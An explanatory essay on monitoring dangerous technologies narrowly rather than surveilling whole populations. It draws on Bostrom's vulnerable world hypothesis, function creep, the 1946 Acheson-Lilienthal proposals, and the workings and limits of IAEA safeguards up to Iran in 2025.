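# Monitoring Dangerous Technologies Without Monitoring Everyone, and How Security Powers Expand

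## What is narrow monitoring, and why is it proposed?

Governments try to prevent new nuclear bombs mostly by tracking nuclear material, rather than by watching everyone who might want a bomb. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, so an inspector who knows where all of that material is also knows a good deal about who could build a weapon, without having to judge who wants one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. These checks leave nearly all of the world's eight billion people alone.

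*Narrow monitoring* observes the specific materials, equipment, facilities or transactions that a dangerous capability requires. Counting uranium is one example. It observes people only when they handle the things being monitored. *Comprehensive surveillance* observes a whole population's activity to find the few who are dangerous. It has to cover everyone because nobody can tell from the outside which people mean harm. *Surveil things, not people*, a blog post by Christiano (2018) whose title describes the narrow option, begins from the possibility that one person's share of humanity's resources might some day be enough to destroy the world.

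Interest in narrow monitoring has spread from nuclear weapons to engineered pathogens and advanced AI, and part of its appeal is political. In a talk on the future of surveillance, Garfinkel (2018) imagined someone who cares nothing for privacy and would happily see a government camera in every home. Even that person would have to deal with everyone else's refusal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made a serious argument for the opposite approach in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argued that some inventions might be so dangerous and easy to use that only comprehensive surveillance could contain them.

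### Five things a government can watch

Several other monitoring targets are broader than uranium but narrower than the whole population. They can be ranked roughly by how much monitoring each one reveals about people who will never do anything dangerous.

Narrow monitoring starts with raw materials such as uranium, which can be tracked without intruding on anyone's privacy. The IAEA aims to detect within one month the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount that could make a bomb. If a month passes without a count, the agency can report that without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) describes a letter of 30 July 2025 in which it reminded the Iranian government of the one-month goal and pointed out that verification of the country's declared stock was overdue.

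Monitoring a facility reveals something about the work of the people inside and perhaps about their employer's trade secrets. Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and some proposals would have outsiders monitor the data centres that house them. A commenter in an online discussion titled *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* doubted that monitoring would stay this limited. If developers learn to train models across ordinary internet connections, monitoring data centres will miss them, and the commenter expected the proposals to grow more invasive in response.

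Monitoring transactions means recording who makes them. Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and synthesis screening checks those orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. To make screening easier, Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He also favours tighter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, which require a seller to establish who the buyer is and often what the purchase is for. Almost all of the people recorded under such rules will be ordinary researchers.

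The fourth target is specialists. In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet the same employees. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this arrangement. It isn't coordinated globally, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and it focuses on access to biological samples when information and technique are becoming the larger concern. Vetting specialists also fits the definition of narrow monitoring less easily, because it monitors people. If it still counts as narrow, that is because it applies only to people who seek a particular job.

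The last target is the general public. Monitoring it is a far bigger step than the others because nobody could avoid it, whereas people can avoid the earlier kinds of monitoring by having nothing to do with uranium, data centres, DNA suppliers or pathogen labs. The usual example is a hypothetical wearable device that Bostrom calls the "freedom tag", which makes little sense without the argument that led him to it.

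### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, it is that continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Civilization counts as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade.

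The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the way the world works now, which has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, so countries have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most actors respond to money, power, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

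Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and surveillance is central to only one. In that kind, which he labels Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. How easy it has to be depends on the harm. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. But if in a year the same group could make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

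The other kinds call for different remedies. One arises when powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive capability, for instance when striking first is safe. Better domestic surveillance might make this worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with firm control over their own populations. Another arises when many people each do a little damage, as in an extreme version of global warming. In that case, the authorities can usually hold polluters to account afterwards. The last arises by accident, when a technology carries a hidden risk that even careful, well-coordinated actors overlook.

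Bostrom argues that gentler remedies would work poorly against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction, and he thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Persuasion, education or better mental health care might reduce that number, but this would lower the risk less than one would expect. Nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be, so the number of willing users needed to bring civilization down might be one, several hundred or many thousands. Bostrom proposes treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people reduces it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by about 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and by about 5 per cent if it spans six. Bostrom's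 own rough estimate is a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

Most narrow monitoring is based on the idea of restricting access to materials, which Bostrom calls a great way to mitigate some threats. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his thought experiment about a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. For such cases, he sees no general protection except extremely effective preventive policing, in which the state monitors its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction.

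In Bostrom's hypothetical "freedom tag" system, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the full range of ways in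 which such a system could be applied.

He also calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not estimate what the system would actually cost. At $140 per person, he argues, it would plausibly save money even if one ignored its value in preventing catastrophe, because the police could use it to nearly eliminate many forms of ordinary crime. Those savings depend on using the system for ordinary policing.

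Such a system might have to be built before any specific danger appears, then kept on standby and largely unused. Bostrom argues that it would take many years to build, while the warning could be as short as hours or days if, for example, a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon.

Bostrom does not say that the world should build a system of universal surveillance, though some readers have taken him to be advocating one. In an exchange about *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay, one reader disputed the statement that, for Bostrom, even a small credence in the hypothesis requires surveilling everyone on earth. The reader held that he claims this only for a biological agent so powerful that a single misuse could kill billions. The reader was right that Bostrom does not think a small credence is enough to require such surveillance,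 but his claim about when it would be needed is somewhat broader. His summary for policymakers also says that a *general* capacity to deal with inventions of this type would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers a reason in favour of such capacity, which is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he says almost nothing about the downsides, on the ground that they are well known, and does not judge the overall balance. He adds that in practice it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as tracking key materials and equipment, know-your-customer rules, and background checks in certain laboratories. These are narrow monitoring, or close to it, but he cautions that they cover only some scenarios and may protect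 only for a while.

### Function creep

Suppose a government built the freedom tag only to catch people making weapons of mass destruction. The cameras would also record shoplifting, love affairs and attendance at protests, and somebody would ask why the police should ignore the shoplifting. Leong (2020), in a forum post titled *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, hoped for a system that looks only for threats above a certain scale. An information science student, commenting as evelynciara, replied that governments would lobby to use it against conventional terrorism as well, and that it would soon become a general-purpose system. The student preferred targeted record-keeping, with synthetic biology companies logging their transactions as American gun dealers record their sales. Leong agreed that a mass system would be terrifying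 but suspected that limited records would fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions. They could both be right, though neither offered much evidence.

The student was describing *function creep*, the use of a power, system or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it more strictly in *The concept of function creep* (2021), as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this account, each step looks like a bit more of the same, but the system eventually becomes a different kind of thing without anyone having debated the difference. The pejorative term is useful because people can use it to call for that debate. The first, broader definition also covers visible changes, such as a legislature voting to let the police search a database that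 it set up for another purpose.

An essay from the AI Now Institute goes further and argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, since being able to add functions is one of their core features. That is persuasive for a system like the freedom tag, which records everything, but less so for a uranium ledger, because a record of the weight and enrichment of the uranium in a certain cylinder does not have much other use. A list of everyone who has ordered DNA has more uses, and a vetting file on a laboratory worker has more still. The ranking by intrusiveness is therefore also, very roughly, a ranking of how tempting it is to use the records for other purposes.

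Bostrom takes the danger seriously and quotes a warning that a network of home cameras would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool if it fell into the wrong hands, even if investigators had activated it only by warrant and used it scrupulously for years. He calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". As a partial remedy, he suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what a decision requires. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

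Garfinkel describes two ways surveillance can go wrong. It can grow until it damages privacy and accountable government, or it can be too weak to catch people who have acquired a cheap means of mass harm. Narrow monitoring therefore has to pass two tests. The first is whether counting material, inspecting sites or checking orders would reveal a dangerous project early enough for someone to stop it. The second is whether the monitoring stays narrow. A system can fail this test by widening its reach, as the commenter on data centres feared, or by acquiring new purposes, even if the other stays the same. Passing only one of the tests is easy, because an agency can nearly always detect more by watching more people, and can stay narrow by watching almost nothing.

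## What makes a technology controllable through its materials?

Counting uranium is informative only because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without it, and the idea of relying on that fact is nearly as old as the bomb. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy for the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Their main author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The consultants started out looking for a way to make inspection provide security, but ended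 up rejecting inspection as the main safeguard.

### The boundaries of the problem

The consultants thought the problem manageable because it had "definable boundaries". They wrote that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if it could come from clay or iron. They were confident that it could not, because only very light or very heavy nuclei release energy on a large scale. Light nuclei release it by fusing, as in the sun, but this takes temperatures of many millions of degrees, which the consultants did not expect anyone to sustain on earth in the foreseeable future. The heaviest nuclei release it by splitting. A single split nucleus is useless, so the neutrons it emits must split others in a chain reaction that keeps going or grows. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain such a reaction.

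Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but someone who started with a fair amount of uranium could use it to make more explosive material. The consultants therefore wanted to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped control. Both elements were easier to control because they seemed to occur in rich concentrations only under very special geological conditions, and industry had little other use for them.

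Some of the consultants' assumptions have held up better than others. By 1954 the United States was testing thermonuclear bombs, which get energy from light nuclei but still depend on uranium or plutonium because a fission explosion has to set them off. The assumptions about geology were less reliable. Wu (1972) pointed out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, uranium was plentiful enough by the 1950s to make control of the mines unworkable. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium remained scarce, so the best place to watch shifted from the mines to the plants that produced them. The consultants had hoped only that their boundaries would hold for the next decade or two.

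### Safe and dangerous activities

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separated dangerous nuclear activities from the rest because nobody wanted to give up nuclear medicine or the prospect of nuclear power. It called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb, or could do so after subtle changes. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium that bombs use) of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. The definition therefore covered uranium mining, even though mining is an early step toward a bomb, as well as enrichment, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

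Radioactive tracers in medicine and small research reactors were clearly safe. Large power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants would allow nations to run them, under some supervision, on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with something that makes it unusable in bombs until a chemist or engineer removes it. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. "Safe" here meant that making weapons was still possible, but slow and conspicuous enough to give other countries time to react.

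Denaturing was the weak part of the proposals. Bernard Baruch, the diplomat who later took them to the United Nations, thought the public overestimated it, and Wu reported a quarter-century later that it had still not been demonstrated in practice. The consultants had conceded that new discoveries might make denatured fuel usable in bombs, and warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

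### Why they rejected inspection alone

In 1946, the consultants unanimously concluded that there was no prospect of security in a plan that let every nation run its own nuclear plants, had them all promise not to make bombs, and sent inspectors to check. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so an inspector in a plutonium plant would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the plutonium.

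The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium in the form of a gas, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments. Above all, the report wanted inspectors to know where scientists and many technical specialists were and whom they worked for, and it thought students would probably have to be covered too. This is an early warning about narrow monitoring, because inspectors who cannot tell from the material alone what its owners intend start collecting information about the owners.

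They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would miss new ways of cheating. But they objected mainly to national rivalry. As long as rival governments ran the dangerous plants, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Nations could lease denatured fuel from it for safe uses. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". The consultants also believed that a secret programme covering every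 step from mine to bomb would be too vast to hide. They hoped that, once the Authority fully controlled the raw materials, it would need no elaborate inspection of anything else. The proposal would have kept monitoring narrow by giving one body a world monopoly over an industry.

Baruch, a financier who had advised two presidents, presented a modified version in June 1946. After objections from mining interests, he replaced ownership of the mines with a vaguer "dominion" over ores. He also added penalties for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. The United States would keep its bombs until effective safeguards were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it rejected international ownership and inspection as violations of sovereignty. The talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet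 Union had exploded its own bomb.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", because global mistrust and conflicting interests were more than enough to cause it. That seems right, and it makes the plan poor evidence about whether controlling materials can work, since nobody tried it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects plants that nations own, which is closer to the arrangement the consultants rejected than to the one they wanted.

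### When the ingredients are everywhere

The 1946 proposals depended on the lucky fact that nuclear bombs require scarce materials. Bostrom imagines a case without that luck, which he calls "easy nukes", where a bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. What could a government have done if it had learned of such a bomb early?

A government might try to suppress dangerous knowledge. Bostrom imagines a ban on nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. In his scenario, universities close their physics departments, the dismissed physicists speculate about why, and some guess correctly and tell others. Scientists abroad discover the same thing independently.

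The other option is to remove the ingredients. No modern society can do without metal. A government could stop glass production and confiscate windowpanes, but broken glass would remain in the landscape for years, and some people would hide batteries before the police came for them. Enforcement would require paid informants, frequent raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the *optimistic* scenario, because in the other one society breaks down. Because everybody has glass, controlling it would mean monitoring everybody.

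A material is easier to restrict before many parts of the economy need it. In 1946 hardly anyone had a use for uranium, so a government could restrict it without disrupting ordinary life much.

The history of other bans supports the same conclusion. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s, for instance, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code is easy to move. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. He also considers it lucky that nuclear weapons need rare substances, refined at great expense in facilities that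 have no other use.

### Five conditions

Comparing uranium with glass suggests five conditions for controlling a technology through a material, though neither Bostrom nor the consultants drew up such a list.

The material must be *indispensable*, meaning that a dangerous project cannot easily substitute something else. It must also be *scarce*, meaning that few people make or hold it. An input that meets both conditions is a *control point*. Glass in the thought experiment is indispensable, but it is not a control point because many people make or hold it.

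The material must be *detectable*, meaning that an outsider can find and measure it, or at least find the plant that makes it. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that enrichment would probably always need plants like these, but added that this was "not a law of nature". That caution was wise, because a centrifuge plant can be far smaller. *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, an American study from the 1970s, said that nobody could conceal a gaseous diffusion plant, but also noted that centrifuges, which the wartime project had explored and abandoned, were coming back as a cheaper method.

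The material must be *separable from ordinary use*, meaning that it should have few innocent users and their use should look different from a dangerous one. Uranium had few innocent users in 1946, but their use was hard to tell from a dangerous one because a reactor for electricity could also make plutonium. The consultants wanted the Authority to have a monopoly partly to get around this problem.

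Finally, these conditions must be *likely to last*. Bostrom thinks it sensible to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make a bomb easier to build. The consultants proposed almost the opposite. They wanted the Authority to do frontier research, including on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if the boundaries had moved.

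The scores below are rough judgements about fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb), synthetic DNA and the specialised chips used to train AI models.

| Condition | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indispensable | Yes. There is no nuclear bomb without it. | Partly. It is needed to build many pathogens from a sequence, but not to grow one from a natural sample. | Yes for training the most capable models, much less for running a finished one. |
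| Scarce | Yes. Ore is common, but few plants can make weapons-grade material. | No. It is a routine purchase for laboratories, although there are far fewer suppliers than buyers. | Partly. Few firms make the best chips, but they sell them in large numbers. |
| Detectable | Mostly. It is radioactive and inspectors can weigh it, but small plants are easier to hide. | Partly. A supplier can read the sequence in an order, but a delivered tube is practically invisible. | Partly. Big data centres are conspicuous. Single chips and the purpose of a computation are not. |
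| Separable from ordinary use | Partly. It has few users, but the same plant can serve power or bombs. | Barely. Nearly all orders are for legitimate research, some of it on pathogens. | Barely. The same chips do ordinary commercial work. |
| Likely to stay so | Mostly. The physics is fixed, but the size of the plants is not. | Doubtful. Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on the bench. | Doubtful. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. |

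Strength on one condition does not make up for failure on another, so adding the scores together would be misleading. For example, an essential ingredient is useless as a control point if everyone owns it. Fissile material is the only one of the three without a serious failure. DNA is weakest on scarcity, and the main problem with chips is that dangerous uses look like harmless ones.

Laws can change some of the scores. Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers would create the scarcity that the technology lacks. The Authority's monopoly would have made uranium separable by outlawing every other use of it. Such laws are more disruptive when an industry already depends on the material. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear technology was used in only a few places between 1943 and 1951, and that its economic value was still unclear. By the time they wrote,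 AI was already a major economic technology used around the world, and they thought the nuclear supply chain was easier to control than AI's without disrupting industry.

### Why a short list helps

Watching a few thousand sites also produces far fewer false alarms than watching everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitoring system detects every guilty party but also flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent. If *b* is the share of those monitored who are guilty and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *b* / (*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

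If the system screens 8 billion people, of whom 8,000 are plotters (Bostrom's figure of one in a million), it finds all 8,000 but also raises about 8 million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If it screens 5,000 sites, of which 5 are violating the rules, it finds all 5 and raises about 5 false alarms, so about half of the alarms are real.

The system is equally accurate in both cases. A larger share of the alarms about sites are real because the example assumes that one site in 1,000 is a violator, compared with one person in a million. If violators were as rare among sites as plotters are among people, a list of 5,000 sites would usually contain none, and all of the roughly five alarms would be false. A shorter list always reduces the work of checking alarms, but each alarm is more likely to be real only if violators make up a larger share of the list.

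A determined government might be able to handle eight million false alarms from a single check of each person. At an hour each, about 4,000 people could clear them in a year, and a frightened world could certainly afford to hire them. But Bostrom's freedom tag would run all the time. With the same error rate *per day*, clearing the alarms would take about 1.5 million full-time staff, and the average innocent wearer would come under suspicion about once every three years. For half of the alarms from a single check to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

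The example leaves out several problems. No real system detects everything, and plotters learn what sets off the alarm. Errors can also cluster, as when one badly designed instrument raises alarms at hundreds of sites on the same day. A false alarm about a site may take longer to resolve than one about a person, especially if it amounts to accusing a government of building a bomb.

The most serious omission is undeclared sites. Suppose five more violators work at places that are not on the list. The system still detects every violation at the sites it watches, and half of its alarms are still real, but it now misses half of the dangerous projects, and its own records don't show this. Screening the whole population avoids this gap, at least in principle. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that nobody could hide a complete weapons programme because it would involve so many large and peculiar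 undertakings. That argument is good for a plant the size of Oak Ridge, but much weaker for a centrifuge hall that looks like a warehouse, or for a DNA synthesiser on a laboratory bench. To find those, inspectors would have to examine purchases, shipments and electricity use, and eventually the people behind them.

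## How well has nuclear monitoring worked?

Since its first inspection in 1962, the IAEA has kept good accounts of the material that governments declare. It has been much worse at finding what they hide, and it can lose track of declared material within days if a government stops letting inspectors in.

The International Atomic Energy Agency gets its authority mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have neither obligation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's conclusions for 2024 covered only selected facilities in those five states and particular items in India, Israel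 and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty.

### Counting the material

Safeguards start when a government describes each nuclear plant to the IAEA, before any nuclear material arrives. The description includes the plant's layout and how material will move through it. The agency uses it to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone, and the government reports the figures to the agency. Inspectors then audit the ledgers, count and weigh containers, and take samples for laboratory analysis.

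They also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets a significant quantity for each kind of material. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but they are not minimums, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The traditional goals for how quickly to detect a diversion are roughly based on those times.

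| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
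| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

At least once a year or so, the operator measures the whole stock and closes the books with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator finds 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

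At an ordinary power reactor, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count. Any other result points to a mistake or something worse, such as theft. But plants that enrich uranium or process plutonium handle gas, powder and liquid. Some of the material sticks to the pipes, and every instrument is slightly inaccurate, so the result is almost never exactly zero, and sometimes the plant appears to have gained material.

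The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 0.2 per cent at enrichment plants and 1 per cent at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle, 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

That 80 kg is a standard deviation, so a loss would have to be well above 80 kg to be detected reliably. If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant with nothing missing would trigger it one year in twenty, they would have to ignore any measured shortfall below about 130 kg. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. It would reach 95 per cent only if they took about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

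Closing the books more often helps against sudden theft. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, with an uncertainty of just under 7 kg if the error stays proportional. Under the same alarm rule, inspectors would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg that month, but an honest plant would now set off a false alarm about once every 20 months. Inspectors would still be very unlikely to detect a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month, especially if a badly calibrated instrument repeated the same error each time. The 1 per cent figure dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But its measurements would have to be about 30 times as accurate as that figure to give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg over a year.

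### Seals and cameras

Inspectors therefore watch the material as well as measure it. After checking a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Some seals are simple single-use devices, and others contain a circuit that logs every opening. Cameras cover the places where material is stored or moved, and radiation detectors register spent fuel as it passes through a gateway. Where the government agrees, some of this equipment sends its data straight to the agency.

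Seals and cameras are meant to preserve what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge*. If inspectors measured a container in March and its seal is intact in June, they don't need to measure it again. Surveillance also makes it harder to exploit measurement errors in the accounts, because a thief who might hide the loss of 8 kg among those errors would still have to carry the material out past cameras and detectors. The IAEA also plans for operators who swap real fuel for dummies or borrow material from another plant during inspections.

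Seals and cameras cannot replace accounts of nuclear material. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, since someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors can find out only by measuring the material again. If they lose continuity of knowledge for a whole country, they have to remeasure all of its material at once.

The system is fairly narrow at this stage. A government can ask the agency to draw a separate balance area around a commercially secret process, so inspectors concentrate on what goes in and out. The cameras record workers only where people handle nuclear material or could remove it.

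### Iraq's secret programme

These methods work only at places inspectors know about. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without reporting any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. The inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium by several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s and later abandoned as inefficient. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

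Inspectors were checking accounts that did not include the uranium in Iraq's secret programme, so more accurate measurements would not have exposed it. Declared material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

The agency needed ways to look for things that a government had left out of its declarations, and one was environmental sampling. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, so an inspector wipes a surface with an ultra-clean cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory. Analysts can measure single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and the mix of isotopes may show, for instance, that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared. The method is so sensitive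 that dust from an earlier visit can spoil a sample. Inspectors work in pairs, and can swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter so that the laboratory can check for contamination.

Samples taken in North Korea in 1992 indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two other sites, as its existing agreement with North Korea allowed. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency had detected a false declaration but could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

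### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check that a government's declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers. It needed new powers for the rest, so in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each government may choose to accept.

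A government that accepts the Protocol has to report much more. Ordinary safeguards leave out uranium mining, the activity that the 1946 consultants most wanted to control, but the Protocol requires information about mines and ore plants. It also covers certain nuclear waste, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit some of these places, enter other buildings on a nuclear site, and take samples at locations where the government has declared no nuclear material.

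Effective monitoring needed a broader remit in this case. The Protocol's new duties reached companies and researchers who might never handle uranium. The purpose was still to find out whether a country was diverting or hiding nuclear material, so the Protocol is not function creep as defined earlier. Governments also negotiated it openly and could refuse it.

A later, less visible change began in the early 2000s, when the IAEA moved away from applying one standard plan to each type of plant. It started to consider "the State as a whole", designing inspections around the plausible technical routes by which each country might acquire material for a bomb. Russia and some other governments worried that this would let the agency treat countries unequally, perhaps based on foreign intelligence. In 2014 the agency told its board that the approach added no rights or obligations. It now lists six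 factors that may shape a country's plan, such as the country's nuclear industry and record of cooperation, and describes the list as exhaustive. Its analysis of the routes to a bomb excludes any judgement about whether the country intends to build one, which helps keep the monitoring narrow.

The wider remit has also allowed the agency to inspect some places less. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a country that has accepted the Protocol, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It may then reduce its checks at some declared plants. The disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace counted 72 countries with this conclusion in the early 2020s, and 60 where the agency was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. Another 45 had safeguards on all their material but no Protocol in force, so the agency could vouch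 only for what their governments had declared.

Even with the Protocol, inspectors cannot search wherever they like. They usually have to give at least a day's notice and specify the place, and the government can shield sensitive equipment from view. They may take samples at a particular location, but not across a wide area until the agency's board has approved the method and procedures. A government can also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine, once it has arranged this with the agency. So the Protocol makes another programme like Iraq's harder to hide, but inspectors still need a clue about where to look.

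### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in the 12-day war that followed. Until then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had been in Iranian facilities almost every day. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times article *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency can no longer say where this uranium is.

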